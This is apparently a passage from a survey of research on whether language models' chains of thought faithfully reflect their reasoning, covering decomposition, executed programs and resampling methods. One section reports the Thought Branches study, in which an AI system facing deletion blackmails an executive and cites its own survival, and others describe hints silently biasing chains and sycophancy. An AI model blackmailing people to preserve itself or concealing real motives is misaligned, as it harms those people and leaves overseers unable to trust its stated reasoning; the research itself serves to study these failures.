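The evidence is better on whether selection and search produce valid steps, because people can check a step's validity by reading it. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The solutions came from Llama and Qwen models, and the selection and search methods included best-of-N, a vote weighted by a verifier's scores and two kinds of tree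 search.

More samples generally produced more solutions that were sound throughout. But with every method the researchers used, a gap remained between the share of solutions with correct answers and the share with sound working, and it was wider on harder problems. Solutions that counted towards pass@k were flawed especially often, so a model never wrote a valid solution to some of the problems it appears to solve when given many attempts.

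Wang and colleagues checked whether the steps were valid, not whether they were faithful, and they didn't test reasoning models. Their result therefore shows only that picking chains with correct answers doesn't guarantee sound arguments, even with a strong verifier.

### Answering subquestions separately

Another approach is to make the answer depend more on the written steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this by splitting questions into subquestions in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. To decide whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, for example, a model lists subquestions about what animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. Fresh copies of the model answer them without seeing the original question. The model then uses the subquestions and their answers to choose "no".

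A hint in the original prompt reaches the copies answering the subquestions only if a subquestion repeats it. The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the subquestions and answers in one continuous text, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Effect of cutting the reasoning | Effect of adding mistakes | Change in accuracy with a biased prompt |
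|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.7% | – | – | −10.5 points |
| Ordinary chain | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

When the model wrote and answered subquestions in one text, its final answer depended more on the steps, but this did not protect it against biased prompts. Answering the subquestions separately did, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because the model may need the same information that could bias a subanswer.

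A hint in the prompt can still introduce some bias, because the model sees the full prompt when it chooses the subquestions and again when it combines the answers. The hint can affect which facts the subquestions cover and how the model weighs them.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to newer models. The researchers wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as a quarrel over an overhanging tree, and varied which side the user was on. They let a model query a copy of itself that hadn't been told which side that was. The model's decisions then resembled those of a model that had never been given this information.

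### Steps that a program executes

A stricter method is to have a program do the final calculation instead of the model. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a problem into a symbolic program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues train models to write a graph of calculations instead of prose. For the apples problem, the graph would contain the numbers 23, 20 and 6, a step that subtracts 20 from 23, and a step that adds 6 to the result. A program would then carry out the steps and return 9.

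The answer now follows from the written steps by construction, but the effect on accuracy depended on the type of problem. Four small models solved an average of 59% of a set of computer-generated word problems when trained on graphs, compared with 49% when trained on ordinary chains. On MATH, a broader set of competition problems, accuracy was only 19% with graphs, compared with 40% with ordinary chains and 61% with free-form reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this partly to free-form methods benefiting from memorised solutions. Many competition problems are also hard to express as a short series of arithmetic operations.

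Senatorov and colleagues also tested whether the models themselves relied on the graphs. They had the models write a graph and then state an answer, edited the graph, and checked whether the stated answer matched the graph's result both before and after the edit. After full training, it matched both times in 48% of cases on the computer-generated problems and 40% on MATH, compared with about 2% on both with prompting alone.

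The most striking failure occurred on a version of GSM8K that changed the meaning of the arithmetic symbols in each problem and gave the new definitions in the prompt. When a program executed Qwen3-4B's graphs with the new definitions, 44.3% of the results were correct. Of the answers the model itself stated, only 0.2% were correct, while 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers. The researchers conclude that the model wrote a suitable graph and then gave a memorised answer.

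The model could also have reached the original answers without having memorised them, by reading its own graph with the ordinary meanings of plus and minus. That would explain why the two percentages are so close. Changing a number in the graph could distinguish the two explanations, because a memorised answer would stay the same while ordinary arithmetic would give a new result.

Execution also can't show why the model wrote a particular program. If a prompt hints that the answer to the apples problem is 18, the model might write 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 × 6 = 18. The computer would carry out both steps correctly, and the program wouldn't show that the model multiplied because of the hint. A model that misunderstands the problem can also write a wrong program that runs without error. On the altered GSM8K problems, wrong operations or formulas caused 72–87% of the failures.

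A model can write an answer it already has into a program. When Senatorov and colleagues used GPT-4o to prepare training examples, they required every graph to end in an operation so that GPT-4o couldn't just write the answer as a number and leave the other steps unused. But if the answer were 9, a graph ending in 9 + 0 would satisfy this rule and could still leave the other steps unused.

### Redrawing a chain from each sentence

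Sampling can help in a different way, as a tool for measuring which parts of a chain matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 chains that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten mathematics problems. To test a sentence, they did the following:

1. They cut the chain just before the sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations.
2. They kept the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning from the original.
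3. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.

If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ with a different sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share with the original one, the importance of the sentence is

$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

A sentence scores zero if it makes no difference to the answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work scored higher on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

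In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. The early-answering test misses this rise, because the model still couldn't give the correct answer if stopped there, before doing the conversion.

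In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in this measure. It rises when probability moves between irrelevant wrong answers, and it becomes unreliable when nearly every new continuation starts with the same idea, because few different ones remain. They instead measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the chain's final answer, using 50 continuations at each point.

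By this measure, few steps mattered. In a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps in the main test set clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In another chain, the model checked for its own mistakes twice, in almost the same words. One check had no effect, but the other found a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Readers can't easily tell such steps apart. Du and colleagues tested language models as judges of which steps were important, and without special training even the best scored far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Training helped much more in chains with wrong answers than in chains with correct ones. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar mismatch between the links that the text suggests between steps and those measured inside QwQ-32B. The internal measurements predicted the links in the text no better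 than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it.

A step can score zero and still be faithful and necessary. In the apples problem, a capable model will subtract 20 from 23 in almost every continuation, so writing that step barely changes its chance of answering 9. The method finds steps that noticeably change the chance of reaching an answer, so it can miss a routine calculation that the answer depends on.

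### Stated reasons that make little difference

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to check whether a model's stated motives affected its decisions. In their test scenario, a company plans to wipe an AI system, which learns from emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some chains, the stated reason for blackmailing the executive was that the system's survival came first.

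A model may make the same point again after such a sentence is deleted, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain. In all four models they tested, statements about survival usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned how to use the affair had a larger effect. A reader who took the survival statements as the motive would probably have been misled, although the researchers caution that the test can't rule out an unstated motive.

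They also found that editing a chain by hand can understate its influence. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the decision. When they instead sampled until the model wrote such a sentence itself, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. The handwritten sentences fitted the surrounding text less well and often didn't affect what the models wrote next. Earlier tests that inserted mistakes into chains may therefore have understated the influence of some chains.

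### How a hint works through the chain

Macar and colleagues studied hints that chains don't mention, and separated the effect of the prompt from that of the chain. They chose 40 exam questions on which a hint, a professor's wrong opinion, had changed a model's answers. For each question, they took one chain that followed the opinion without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of the chain into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue each opening 100 times.

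The model gave the hinted answer more often as the openings got longer, usually without a sudden jump. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall or when to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

Like the fall in accuracy with longer openings from failed attempts, the rise is partly inevitable, because the researchers picked chains that ended in the hinted answer. Comparing them with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much the hint added. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking chains by their answers.

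Du and colleagues kept the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked a small reasoning model to judge 100 personal disputes, with or without a hint favouring one side. Without the hint, 58% of the chains had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with only 15% with the hint, because the answer was then usually almost certain from the start. The results are compatible, since a hint can make an answer nearly certain while the chain it produces would also lead a model without the hint to that answer.

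Comparing many chains can reveal an influence that none of them mentions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the names, which suggested different ethnicities and genders. Chains almost never mention such biases, but the names changed how often the model gave certain reasons, such as that a candidate was overqualified. On average, differences in the reasons accounted statistically for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between candidates with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of White men, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

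This analysis used 500 chains for every version of every résumé, plus a new continuation from each sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore consider resampling better suited to research than to monitoring models in real time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticises the amount of computation resampling requires, and proposes hiding parts of a finished chain to measure how each later part depends on them.
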